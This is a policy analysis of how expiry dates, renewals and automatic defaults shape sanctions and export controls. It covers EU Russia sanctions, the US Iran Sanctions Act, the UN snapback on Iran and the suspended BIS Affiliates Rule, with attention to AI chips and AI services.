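Member states could fill some gaps themselves. The dual-use regulation lets them control unlisted items for reasons of public security, and other members can apply those controls too. Member states can also adopt national sanctions, as the Baltic states did for Usmanov and Fridman. But national rules would differ, and Russian buyers would look for suppliers in the countries with the loosest ones.

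American law would limit the damage for the most powerful chips. An Nvidia chip in a European warehouse remains subject to the EAR, so sending it to Russia would still need a US licence. Russia is also under a US arms embargo, so the American rule of November 2026 would restrict chip supplies to European data centres that served Russian companies above its threshold. The largest gaps would be in access to European AI models, smaller amounts of computing power, and chips made without American technology.

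Governments could try to avoid all this with a stopgap like the seven-day extension of September 2026. That would also need unanimity, so it would work only if the holdout wanted a deal.

### Whether short terms are worth the bargaining

Short terms probably helped the EU adopt the sanctions in the first place. In 2014 several member states traded heavily with Russia and doubted that sanctions were wise. They could accept a measure that would end without their renewed consent more easily than a permanent one, much as an expiry date made the 1998 encryption limit easier for Wassenaar members to accept. This advantage matters less once a measure has lasted 12 years, but it could matter again if the EU wanted to restrict AI exports to a country that its members disagree about.

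The evidence that expiry dates lead to useful review is more mixed. When the Council renewed the listings in March 2026, it dropped two people and removed five who had died, according to the EEAS. A regular review can correct such mistakes. But the removals of September 2026 had more to do with prisoners and a lawsuit than with any new assessment of the two men. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that nothing had changed. The Council also does not need an expiry date to update its rules on AI, since it added the AI service ban midway through a six-month term.

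Longer terms give governments fewer chances to demand concessions. ntv's *EU verlängert Russland-Sanktionen erstmals um zwölf Monate* (2026), a German report on the June decision, describes the six-month cycle as a potential means of blackmail for critical governments. The Irish government, which chaired the September talks, said the three-year term made the sanctions more stable and predictable. A lasting ban also helps companies such as cloud providers plan. But governments can still bargain over new sanctions, which need unanimity however long the old ones last. At the time of the June renewal, Bulgaria was blocking the next package.

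The length of the term also determines which governments benefit from the unanimity rule. As in the Wassenaar Arrangement, one government can end a measure by blocking its renewal, but can also block its removal before it expires. With six-month terms, the EU could tell Russia that relief was possible within months. Under the current terms, Latvia could keep the economic measures in place until August 2027, and everyone on the blacklist until late September 2029, even if every other member wanted to lift the sanctions as part of a peace agreement.

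A year seems a reasonable compromise for the economic measures, including those on AI. It halves the number of deadlines but still lets the EU offer relief fairly soon. Three years is harder to justify for the blacklist, because evidence about individuals can go out of date. The Council can still remove names during the term, and people on the list can go to court, but the EU no longer has to decide twice a year whether each of them belongs there.

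## Iran sanctions: a US law due to expire in December 2026 and UN measures that returned

The Iran Sanctions Act of 1996 requires the president to punish foreign companies that invest in Iran's oil industry or help it acquire weapons of mass destruction. Congress has extended the Act whenever it was about to expire. The latest extension, passed in September, replaced an expiry date of 31 December 2026 and keeps the Act in force through 2031. A lapse would have changed very little for AI chips, because several other laws ban their export to Iran.

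The UN Security Council chose the opposite default for its own sanctions on Iran. When it lifted them under the 2015 nuclear deal, it agreed that they would return after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. They returned in September 2025.

### Thirty years of extensions

The Act began as the Iran and Libya Sanctions Act, with a term of five years. Congress dropped Libya in 2006.

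| Year | House vote | Senate vote | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 (original) | 415–0 | No recorded vote | August 2001 |
| 2001 | 409–6 | 96–2 | August 2006 |
| 2006 | No recorded vote | No recorded vote | December 2011 |
| 2010 | 408–8 | 99–0 | December 2016 |
| 2016 | 419–1 | 99–0 | December 2026 |
| 2026 | 262–159 | 86–11 | December 2031 |

In 2006 Congress extended the law by eight weeks, to 29 September, while it finished a longer bill. George W. Bush signed that bill on 30 September, a day after the extension expired.

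The Act threatens companies outside the United States with penalties. If the president finds that a company has knowingly made certain investments in Iranian oil, for example, the president must impose at least five penalties from a list. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran* (2026), the list includes refusing the company export licences, cutting it off from American bank loans and barring it from US government contracts. The president can waive the penalties for six months at a time after finding that a waiver is "vital to the national security interests of the United States".

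Presidents were slow to use this power. Bill Clinton waived penalties on a group of foreign oil companies in 1998, and the State Department did not impose any under the Act until September 2010. Congress had extended the law three times by then, which suggests that members valued it mainly as a threat. In 2001, when relations with Iran had improved a little, some members argued that letting the Act expire would look like a concession.

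### What the 2016 extension signalled

The argument over signals was sharper in 2016 because the United States had just made a nuclear deal with Iran. In January, after Iran completed the first steps the deal required, the United States stopped applying many of its sanctions, including the Act's oil penalties. The Act itself was still law and would expire on 31 December.

Iran's leaders said an extension would break the agreement. The United States had promised to carry it out in good faith and not to reimpose the sanctions it had lifted, and renewing the law behind those sanctions looked like preparation to reimpose them. Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, warned that Iran would respond.

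The text of the deal gave this argument little support. It required the United States to stop applying the sanctions, but not to seek changes to the underlying laws until October 2023, eight years after the deal's adoption, or sooner if international inspectors concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Extending the law did not reimpose any sanctions, because its penalties stayed waived. Iran had a better point about the practical effect, since a foreign bank or oil company deciding whether to return to Iran would care how easily the penalties could come back.

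Supporters of the extension wanted that effect. They argued that Iran would have less to fear from cheating if the Act lapsed. Representative Tom Graves of Georgia said an extension would let the incoming Trump administration "quickly slap sanctions back on Iran if violations are discovered", according to *Rep. Tom Graves House Vote To Continue* (2016).

Barack Obama's administration called the extension consistent with the deal but unnecessary, because the president had other powers to punish Iran. Congress had passed the bill by 419–1 and 99–0, more than enough to override a veto, so Obama showed his disagreement by letting it become law on 15 December without his signature. Secretary of State John Kerry renewed the waivers so that nobody would mistake the extension for a return of sanctions.

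Both sides probably overrated the Act. Its extension evidently did not wreck the deal. Iran protested, and President Hassan Rouhani ordered work on nuclear-powered ships, but Iran did not begin to exceed the deal's main limits until 2019, a year after the United States left it. The threat to restore sanctions did not depend on the Act either. When Donald Trump restored them in August 2018, he based his executive order on the national emergency declared in 1995. The order also relied on the Act and several later laws, so a lapse in 2016 might have made the return of sanctions narrower or slower, but it would hardly have prevented it.

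### How Congress extended the Act in 2026

Many members of Congress wanted to remove the expiry date. In May 2025 the House passed the *Solidify Iran Sanctions Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which would have repealed it. One supporter told the House that Iran "cannot wait out our sanctions" (Congressional Record, 2025). Later that month, Senator Tim Scott of South Carolina and four colleagues from both parties introduced a similar bill, *To repeal the sunset provision of the Iran Sanctions Act of 1996* (U.S. Congress, 2025). In July they offered the repeal again as an amendment to the annual defence bill, the NDAA. None of these became law.

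The extension passed as part of a bill about Russia. In July 2026 senators were close to a vote on sanctions against Russia and buyers of its oil, a package that Senator Lindsey Graham had negotiated before his death. Trump asked them to add Iran. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called the Iran provision "a late add" that members would have passed anyway, according to *Senate adding Iran sanctions to Russia bill* (Carney, 2026). Richard Blumenthal, the bill's lead Democrat, at first wanted the Iran provision to pass separately but later agreed to include it. He told Jewish Insider that the original bill had contained an Iran provision (*Senate rolls Iran sanctions extension into Russia sanctions bill*, 2026).

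The Senate passed the package by 86 to 11 on 7 August and the House by 262 to 159 on 16 September, according to the Tehran Times' *Trump signs Russia-Iran sanctions bill* (2026). Trump signed it on 18 September, more than three months before the Act would have expired.

The bill also let the president impose tariffs on importers of Russian oil, and prominent House Democrats feared that Trump would use this power against European allies. The 159 votes against the bill therefore do not show that support for Iran sanctions had collapsed since 2016. When Congress attaches a renewal to a disputed bill, members can no longer vote on the renewal alone, and a foreign government can learn little from the vote count about support for the renewal.

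By the time Trump asked for the extension, the argument that extending the Act would show bad faith had also lost most of its force. In June 2026, after months of fighting, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in which Washington agreed to end "all types of sanctions" as part of a final deal. Extending the Act that month would have sent a confusing message. But fighting resumed within weeks, and on 8 July Trump said he considered the memorandum over.

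The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) supported the extension on the ground that it would keep "critical authorities" in the president's hands. A permanent law would also have done this, but it would have made a promise to end sanctions harder to keep, because Congress would have to repeal the law. With a five-year extension, the law ends if Congress does not renew it, although Congress has never let it expire.

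### Which laws ban AI chips from going to Iran

The Act does not itself ban anyone from selling a chip to Iran. Other laws do that, and most have no expiry date.

| Legal basis | What it covers | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Iran-Iraq Arms Non-Proliferation Act of 1992 | American exports of items on BIS's control list, including AI chips | A new law, though the president can waive it |
| EAR | Licence requirements for most items on the control list, including some foreign-made ones | A BIS rule |
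| Executive orders under IEEPA | Most American goods, technology and services | A presidential decision, or failure to renew the emergency |
| 2010 sanctions act (CISADA) | American goods, technology and services, with exceptions | A presidential certification about Iran's conduct |
| No Technology for Terror Act of 2024 | Certain foreign-made items that depend on American technology | Expiry on 24 April 2031 |
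| Iran Sanctions Act of 1996 | Penalties on foreign companies for oil and weapons dealings | Expiry at the end of 2031 |

The termination clause of the Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act (CISADA) is titled "Sunset" but contains no date. Most of the act ends 30 days after the president certifies that Iran has stopped supporting terrorism and has verifiably dismantled its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its ballistic missiles. The president can also waive the export ban at any time by finding that doing so is in the national interest, a much easier condition to meet.

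#### Testing whether a control would survive

Overlapping laws protect a control against a lapse only if they really overlap. For an AI product, this depends on four things:

1. Whether the expiring law bans the export itself or does something else, such as punishing third parties.
2. Whether another law covers the same product and the same kind of transaction.
3. Whether that other law borrows its end date or its penalties from the expiring one.
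4. Whether the other law requires officials to act or only allows them to.

Shipping an Nvidia H200 from California to Tehran would remain restricted under four other measures if the Iran Sanctions Act lapsed in December 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Iran export controls*, the exporter needs permission for most items on the control list, which includes advanced AI chips. The 1992 law separately prohibits such exports unless the president finds a waiver "essential to the national interest". The 2010 act also prohibits the sale, as do the Treasury's sanctions rules, which rest on the 1995 emergency.

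Fewer legal restrictions cover an ordinary office computer. If it is classified as EAR99, the 1992 law does not apply, because that law covers only listed items. The ban then depends mainly on the emergency orders and the 2010 act. Trump last renewed the Iran emergency for a year in March 2026 (White House, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran*, 2026). If a president let it end, the 2010 act would still ban American exports to Iran. A 2006 law also requires some of the executive orders to stay in effect until the president terminates them and notifies Congress. Without the emergency, the sanctions would have a less familiar legal basis, and companies would probably challenge the details.

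A company that rents processors or sells model access to an Iranian customer might not be exporting anything that BIS controls, but the emergency orders and the 2010 act also cover services. The 2010 act has exceptions for some internet communications, so the limits of those exceptions could matter more than the chip rules for a few online AI tools.

#### Chips made outside the United States

Most advanced AI chips are made in Asia, so a ban on exports from the United States alone would not keep them from reaching Iran. BIS controls them through a "foreign direct product rule", which applies American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. BIS already had such a rule for Iran, but the *No Technology for Terror Act*, which Congress passed in April 2024, required a broader one.

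Under the text that passed the House, a sale needs a licence if it meets two conditions. First, the item must be the direct product of specified American technology or software, or come from a factory whose main equipment is such a product. Second, the seller must know that the item is going to Iran, or into equipment that is made in Iran or bound for it. There are exceptions for food, medicine and some communications products. A chip made in Taiwan on American equipment could meet the first condition, and a Dubai reseller who knew the buyer was in Tehran would meet the second.

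This act's authority ends in April 2031, seven years after it became law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the act's requirements into the EAR in its *Iran Foreign Direct Product Rule* (2024). Until the act expires, the Commerce Secretary can waive them only by finding that a waiver is in the national interest and sending Congress a report. The rule could continue after that because ECRA, which has no expiry date, gives BIS broad power to control foreign-made items. But BIS would no longer have to keep the rule, and could narrow it as it can any other.

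So when a law expires, an overlapping law can keep its restriction in place but change who controls it. That loss of control is easy to overlook because exporters would notice no difference on the day the law expires.

#### What would have lapsed with the Iran Sanctions Act

A lapse would have affected a few penalties relevant to AI. The Act covers anyone who supplies goods or technology knowing that they would materially help Iran acquire weapons of mass destruction, or destabilising amounts of advanced conventional weapons. It could cover a trader who sold AI servers to an Iranian weapons laboratory. The president would no longer have had to punish that trader under the Act, but could still have frozen the trader's assets under an emergency order on weapons proliferation, which does not depend on the Iran emergency.

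Some later laws also rely on the Act's penalties. A 2012 law directs the president to impose at least five of the 1996 Act's penalties on foreigners who knowingly support Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a branch of its armed forces. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act's termination date applies to this provision too. The same is true of penalties for insuring Iran's tankers, buying its government debt and trading with its energy and shipping industries. Letting the Act expire in 2026 would therefore weaken these measures as well.

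Congress avoided this kind of accident when it replaced the Export Administration Act with ECRA in 2018. Many laws imposed restrictions on governments, including Iran's, that officials had designated as sponsors of terrorism under the old act. ECRA therefore kept those designations in force and provided that references to the old act's designation section would count as references to its own.

FDD Action's *Cosponsor the Bipartisan Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act* (2026), an appeal from an advocacy group that favours pressure on Iran, called the bill an urgent national security priority, partly because the Act was about to expire. Lester (2026) gives reason to doubt the urgency in *US Congress research service updates Iran sanctions report*, pointing out that sanctions on the same conduct would have remained available under executive orders and other statutes. A lapse would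 have made some duties optional, and the president could already waive most of the duties.

Deliberate sanctions relief would have threatened the chip ban more than a lapse. When the Treasury authorises an export to Iran of an item subject to the EAR, the exporter does not need separate permission from BIS. The Treasury can also grant relief quickly. In June 2026 it issued a general licence for sales of Iranian oil the week after the memorandum. The licence was meant to last until 21 August, but the Treasury revoked it on 7 July, so oil buyers who had relied on the end date lost more than six weeks.

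### Resolution 2231 and the snapback

The Security Council endorsed the nuclear deal in Resolution 2231, adopted unanimously in July 2015. The resolution ended six earlier resolutions on Iran once the country had taken its first steps under the deal, and replaced them with lighter restrictions. Those ended in stages, counted from the deal's adoption on 18 October 2015:

- The restrictions on most conventional arms ended after five years, in October 2020.
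- The restrictions on missile technology ended after eight years, in October 2023.
- The remaining nuclear provisions, and the resolution itself, would end after ten years, in October 2025.

The missile restrictions covered goods and technology on an international list, the Missile Technology Control Regime Annex, according to the U.S. Congress' *Fight CRIME Act* (2024). A supplier could ship them to Iran only if the Council approved the transfer in advance.

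These were ordinary sunset clauses, so keeping a restriction past its end date required a new resolution. The United States proposed one to extend the arms restrictions in August 2020. Only the United States and the Dominican Republic voted for it, Russia and China voted against, and the other 11 members abstained. The resolution failed, and the restrictions expired on schedule.

Snapback reversed the default for the sanctions that the Council had lifted. It worked as follows:

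1. A state that was party to the deal notified the Council of "significant non-performance" by another party.
2. The Council had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to.
3. If no such resolution passed, the six earlier resolutions applied again.

A Security Council resolution needs nine votes out of 15 and no veto from the five permanent members: Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. Normally, Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions on Iran. This procedure kept the Council's voting rules but had it vote on whether to continue the sanctions relief. Britain, France or the United States could therefore restore the sanctions with a veto, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to prevent it.

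#### September 2025

Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on 28 August 2025, less than two months before Resolution 2231 was due to end. By then Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, above the deal's limit of 3.67 per cent, and international inspectors had left the country after American and Israeli airstrikes that June. The Europeans offered to support a delay if Iran resumed talks with the United States, let inspectors back in and accounted for its enriched uranium, but the two sides did not agree.

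On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria voted for it, nine members voted against and two abstained. The resolution was five votes short of passing, so no veto was needed to block it. Russia and China then proposed a six-month extension of Resolution 2231, which failed by the same margin on 26 September. The old sanctions returned a day later, at midnight Greenwich time.

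The approaching end of Resolution 2231 helps explain the timing of the snapback. The power to restore sanctions would have expired on 18 October 2025, and the Europeans would then have needed a new resolution, which Russia and China could veto. This gave them a reason to use the power before they lost it. The snapback extended the Council's oversight of Iran indefinitely instead of letting it end in October, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *Report to Congress on Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026).

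#### Whether the snapback was valid

Iran, Russia and China say that the sanctions never legally returned and that Resolution 2231 ended on schedule in October 2025. They argue that the Europeans had not properly used the deal's procedure for settling disputes before going to the Council. They also argue that the Europeans could not rely on the deal because they had broken it themselves, for example by keeping missile-related sanctions that they should have lifted in October 2023.

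The Europeans reply that they had started the dispute procedure in January 2020 and that Iran's breaches were much more serious. The resolution's text mostly supports them. It encourages the parties to settle disputes under the deal, but the 30 days start when a party gives notice of a breach, and the Council does not first have to decide whether that party has fully complied itself.

The United States had tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, but nearly every other Council member, including Britain and France, refused to recognise the notice. The main dispute was whether the United States was still a party. That objection did not apply to the three European governments in 2025, because they had never left the deal.

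The legal argument has practical consequences whoever is right, because UN sanctions work through national laws. An automatic default can restore a rule without making powerful governments enforce it. The EU restored its own measures on 29 September 2025, but if China treats the UN sanctions as void, a Chinese supplier has little reason to obey them.

#### What the restored measures mean for AI goods

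The restored resolutions do not mention AI chips, which hardly existed as a separate product when the Council adopted the last of them in 2010. They could still apply to AI-related goods in three ways.

Governments must block supplies of items on the UN's nuclear and missile lists. The missile list includes some computers, mainly those built to withstand extreme temperatures or radiation, or designed for use in missiles. It probably doesn't cover a standard data-centre processor.

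Governments must also stop unlisted items that they determine would contribute to uranium enrichment, certain other nuclear work or systems for delivering nuclear weapons. For example, a government could apply this to a cluster of AI processors meant for simulating a warhead's re-entry. But each government makes that judgement itself, so a shipment that is illegal from one country could be legal from another.

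The asset freeze is simpler to apply. Like the EU's blacklist, it forbids providing economic resources to those listed, so it would ban selling a server to a listed Iranian missile company no matter how ordinary its chips were.

For chips that depend on American technology, the UN measures add little to the American ban. They would matter more for a Chinese AI chip made without American technology, but China's refusal to recognise the measures also weakens them most in that case.

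### Two opposite defaults

| | Iran Sanctions Act | UN snapback |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Penalties end on a fixed date | Sanctions return 30 days after a complaint |
| What prevents the default | A law passed by both houses, normally with the president's signature | A resolution with nine votes and no veto |
| Who benefits from deadlock | Iran and companies that trade with it | Governments that want sanctions |
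| Latest outcome | Congress extended the Act in September 2026 | The sanctions returned in September 2025 |

The US law lapses unless Congress renews it, which seems a weaker default than the UN's, but Congress agrees so widely about Iran that it has always renewed the law. The Security Council is divided, so under an ordinary sunset clause Russia or China could have ended the UN sanctions by blocking a renewal, as they helped to do with the arms restrictions in 2020. Snapback suited the Council because it let three governments restore sanctions without persuading the other members.

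Under the same design, EU sanctions on Russia would have continued unless governments voted unanimously to lift them, so Hungary could not have threatened to let them lapse. But every government would also have had a veto over peace terms that involved lifting sanctions, and it would have been much harder to get cautious members to agree to the design. Iran accepted snapback because it came with immediate relief and a ten-year limit. A government negotiating limits on AI chips could offer a similar trade, lifting controls at once while keeping a temporary power to restore them. Because delivered chips can't be recalled, the threat of restoring controls would work best against a buyer that still needed more chips.

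## The suspended Affiliates Rule, which takes effect unless the suspension is renewed

In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extends the licence requirements for blacklisted organisations to foreign companies at least half owned by them. Six weeks later it suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. As with the UN snapback, the restriction returns if nobody acts, but it does so on a set date and without anyone having to complain first. BIS has extended the suspension once, to 10 January 2027. China paused some of its own export controls under the truce, and they also return unless it renews the pause.

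### Which companies the rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to apply an Entity List entry only to the named company and any branches that were not legally separate from it. A separately incorporated subsidiary could keep buying American goods unless BIS listed it too. BIS worried that listed companies were creating new firms to get around the restrictions, and it had to keep publishing rules to add those firms by name.

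The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025, with a temporary licence for some transactions until 28 November. BIS borrowed the rule's ownership test from the US Treasury, which has long treated a company as blocked if sanctioned parties own half or more of it. BIS applies the test to owners on the Entity List or a separate list of military end users, and to some people and companies under Treasury sanctions.

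BIS adds up the stakes of all listed owners, including stakes they hold through other companies. The National Law Review gives the example of two Entity List companies, A and B, that own 30 and 20 per cent of C, which is on no list. Suppose exporters need a licence to send A anything on the control list, and BIS reviews their applications case by case. Suppose they also need a licence to send B anything subject to the EAR, and BIS presumes it will refuse.

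1. The stakes add up to 50 per cent, so the rule covers C.
2. The strictest owner's terms apply, so exporters must treat C like B, even though B has the smaller stake. They could send A an ordinary EAR99 office computer without a licence, but they would need one for C and would probably not get it.
3. If C owns half of another foreign company, D, the rule covers D as well. A and B have a combined economic interest in D of only 25 per cent (half of 50), but BIS tests each link in the chain separately.
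4. If A sells one percentage point of its stake, the total falls to 49 per cent and the rule no longer covers C or D automatically.

The test is based only on ownership, so A and B could keep control of C's board after the sale. BIS tells exporters to treat a large minority stake or shared directors as a warning sign, and it asked for comments on whether to lower the threshold.

Exporters have to do much more work under the rule. They can no longer rely on checking a customer's name against the government's combined blacklist, which does not include unnamed subsidiaries. If an exporter knows that a listed company owns part of a customer but doesn't know how much, it must find out, get a licence or find an exception that applies. BIS can also penalise an exporter that did not know a sale was illegal.

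A company that the rule covers can ask for an exclusion. The committee that decides has members from several departments. It can add a name to the Entity List by majority vote but must be unanimous to change an entry, so one department can keep a subsidiary under the rule.

### Why ownership matters for Chinese AI and chip groups

Large technology groups have many subsidiaries and can create more, so BIS repeatedly had to add Huawei affiliates to the Entity List. Under the Affiliates Rule, a new foreign subsidiary that Huawei owned outright would face Huawei's restrictions from the day it was founded, whatever its name or country.

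The rule adds less to the controls on the most advanced AI chips, which already need a licence if the customer's parent company is based in China. But it could change how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews the application. BIS now reviews H200 exports to China case by case, but its general policy for companies on the Entity List is a presumption of denial (BIS, 2025). While the rule is suspended, an unlisted cloud subsidiary of a Chinese group on the Entity List can apply under the easier policy, but it would probably face the stricter one if the rule returned.

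The bigger change would be for less advanced products, such as ordinary servers, weaker processors and parts for chip plants, because many of these need a licence only because of who the customer is. The rule would also extend the controls on foreign-made goods that apply to some listed companies to those companies' subsidiaries. A factory outside the United States that uses American technology could need a US licence to supply a subsidiary that it can now supply without one.

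The Affiliates Rule extends a listing down the ownership chain but not up. BIS listed a Singapore-based unit of Alibaba in November 2026. Even if the rule had been in force, that listing alone would have extended only to the foreign companies that the unit owned, not to Alibaba or its other subsidiaries.

BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would reduce licence applications by only 245. That figure probably understates the rule's effect on trade, because companies that expect a refusal may drop a customer without applying.

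### How BIS suspended the rule

On 9 October 2025, ten days after the rule took effect, China announced broad new controls on rare earths, batteries and industrial diamonds. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a one-year truce. According to Mondaq (2026), the United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule in exchange for China suspending its rare earth restrictions. The White House announced the American side of the deal in a fact sheet on 1 November, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

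Effective 10 November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the rule's new provisions from the regulations rather than just promising not to enforce them. The same document included 12 instructions that would put the provisions back on 10 November 2026 without any official having to sign anything. BIS described the period after their return as "extending indefinitely".

This reverses the usual effect of a sunset clause. Officials have to act to keep the control from applying, so if they are busy or cannot agree, exporters face stricter rules. The standard for renewing the suspension is very low. BIS wrote that it would keep evaluating American security and foreign policy interests during the pause, but it does not have to report its findings or show that the danger has changed.

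The suspension also goes further than a deal with China required. Baker McKenzie points out that it applies to listed companies everywhere. The rule is therefore also suspended for subsidiaries of listed Russian companies, although other American restrictions on Russia still apply to them.

Some lawyers expected the suspension to cause confusion, and ArentFox Schiff (2025) feared that the rule would "continue to lurk" in the regulations like the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule. The comparison is a little unfair because BIS set a date for the Affiliates Rule to return, but the date doesn't help exporters unless they know whether it will change.

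### The renewal of 2026

Exporters could plan little from the first public hints about renewal. In April 2026, a reporter asked China's Commerce Ministry whether there were plans to extend the pause on its rare earth controls. The ministry's spokesman restated the existing end date and said the two sides would keep talking, according to People's Daily Online's *中国商務部、レアアース輸出規制についてコメント* (2026). By July, the United States was expected to delay the Affiliates Rule again, according to press reports.

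| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 September | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng hold talks in New York |
| 23 September | They meet again in Washington, and Bessent announces that the truce will run to 10 January |
| 24 September | Trump and Xi meet in Washington |
| 26 October | The US Trade Representative proposes a two-month extension of a related pause on port fees for Chinese ships |
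| 5 November | BIS releases the rule that extends the suspension |
| 6 November | Bessent and He speak by video, and the Trade Representative extends the pause on port fees and 178 tariff exclusions |
| 9 November | The Federal Register publishes the BIS rule, which takes effect at once, and China announces its own extensions |
| 10 November | The Affiliates Rule would have returned |

Bessent made the announcement in a Fox News interview. The Straits Times' *US Treasury chief says to extend China trade truce until January* quotes him saying the extension would "give us more time to see what we can do on the economic front". He was talking about the truce as a whole, but a US official indicated that the suspension of the Affiliates Rule would move to the same date. BIS took another 43 days to release the legal text.

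Law firms gave exporters different advice in the meantime. In early October, an alert in the National Law Review (2026) said that the government had not explicitly confirmed that the extension covered the Affiliates Rule, and advised companies to assume that it might return. A mid-October alert on Mondaq said that BIS would extend the suspension "accordingly", but that a formal notice was still necessary. Another Mondaq alert, *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026), told exporters to start applying for licences for important customers. It also said incorrectly that the rule, which had applied for six weeks in 2025, had never taken effect.

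As late as 28 October, Dechert's *BIS Affiliates Rule* (2026) warned clients that the licence requirements would return on 10 November because BIS had published nothing to stop them. All the firms had the same facts. Bessent's statement made an extension very likely, but only a notice in the Federal Register could change the date. An exporter with a shipment due in mid-November had to either pay for ownership checks that might be unnecessary or risk making an illegal sale.

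BIS then gave five days' notice, more than it gave for the same-day extensions of the Huawei licence. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) found that BIS gave no substantive reason beyond the need to extend the existing pause. More than a year after issuing the original rule, BIS also again put off considering the 29 public comments on it. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says BIS could do this because ECRA exempts it from the usual rulemaking duties.

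The new end date was also slightly unclear. Crowell & Moring wrote that the suspension runs "through" 10 January, which suggests the rule would return on 11 January. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) gave 10 January as the date the rule takes effect. A cautious exporter would use the earlier date.

### What China suspended

China's suspensions cover several sets of measures, which its Commerce Ministry renewed on two different days in November.

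| Chinese measure | First suspended until | Extended until | Date of the new notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six sets of export controls from October 2025, mostly on rare earths | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 | 9 November |
| Ban on exports of dual-use items to 16 US entities | November 2026 | Two months from 10 November | 9 November |
| Restrictions on business with 11 US entities on the "unreliable entity list" | November 2026 | Two months from 10 November | 9 November |
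| Ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 | 24 November |

China had suspended the October controls through Announcement 70 (China's Ministry of Commerce, *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号*, 2025). The new notice continued the suspension of the same six measures, which UDN's *川習APEC峰會鋪路 中國延長暫停稀土等出口管制2個月* (2026) lists one by one:

- Announcement 55 controls synthetic diamonds and related products.
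- Announcement 56 controls equipment and materials for producing rare earths.
- Announcement 57 controls five rare earth elements: holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium.
- Announcement 58 controls lithium batteries, graphite anode materials and the technology to make them.
- Announcement 61 requires foreign companies to get a Chinese licence before sending specified items from one foreign country to another.
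- Announcement 62 controls rare earth technology and forbids Chinese citizens to help foreign rare earth producers without permission.

Like the American controls on foreign-made goods, Announcement 61 applies to trade that never passes through China. Its suspension therefore helps companies in Europe and Asia that had no part in the truce. These measures are powerful because China dominates the market. It produced 91 per cent of the world's refined magnet rare earths in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

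China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024 in retaliation for American chip controls. These materials are used in semiconductors and military equipment, and China makes 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium. China's Ministry of Commerce suspended the ban in Announcement 72 (*商务部公告2025年第72号*, 2025) and extended the suspension in Announcement 59 of 2026 (World Journal, *對美出口關鍵礦產禁令 中宣布延長暫停期*, 2026). Both announcements also suspend stricter checks on graphite.

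China has only partly reopened this trade. Exporters of the four materials still need an ordinary licence, though officials no longer refuse applications by default, and the ban on sales to the American military remains. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, stresses in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China has paused restrictions specific to the United States but kept its wider control system. World Journal also quotes her as noting that the extension leaves out heavy rare earths such as dysprosium, which are needed for strong magnets in weapons.

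The listed US firms show how much the wording of a concession matters. Global Times' *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 US entities* explains that exporters can apply for a licence to supply the 16 companies while the controls are suspended. According to Libnanews (2026), in November 2025 China ended outright the measures against 15 other American entities that it had decided on that March. Only the 16, which include the drone-boat maker Saronic Technologies, have to wait for another notice in January.

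### What the two-month extension signalled

The short extension could look like a warning that American patience was running out. Bessent had said in September that China was meeting its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other farm products, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). In the call on 6 November he urged He to carry out the Busan commitments "fully and immediately". A former senior US official told The National that some people in the government believed China had "overpromised and underdelivered".

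The timing of the BIS rule weakens this reading. BIS released the extension on 5 November, a day before the call. If Bessent had wanted to use the return of the Affiliates Rule to get more rare earths, he would have had more leverage before the release. Crowell & Moring notes that BIS could reinstate the rule without further notice, so some threat remained. But that would have taken a new decision to break the truce, whereas on 4 November the rule was still set to return without one.

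The diplomatic calendar explains the length better. Trump and Xi met in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. An end date of 10 January leaves time for the three meetings and a few weeks to write down any result. Bessent said in September that the two sides were exploring "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things". He mentioned possible tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, but did not promise a wider agreement by January. Most likely, both governments wanted to keep talking and neither had yet offered enough for another full year.

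The two-month extension gave exporters less information about the rule itself. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) points out that BIS did not change or narrow the text, or say whether it would. BIS could still let the rule return in January, suspend it for years, or trade it away completely.

### Whether the suspension preserves leverage

The case for suspending the rule instead of repealing it is that it can easily return. The United States does not have to draft a new restriction or persuade anyone that it is serious, because the text is ready and the date is public. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs took the words "absent a future extension" in the first suspension as a sign that the rule might remain a negotiating tool. Repeated short extensions let American negotiators ask for something each time. BIS can also still list subsidiaries one at a time, as it did with Megaspeed and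 the Alibaba unit within weeks of extending the pause.

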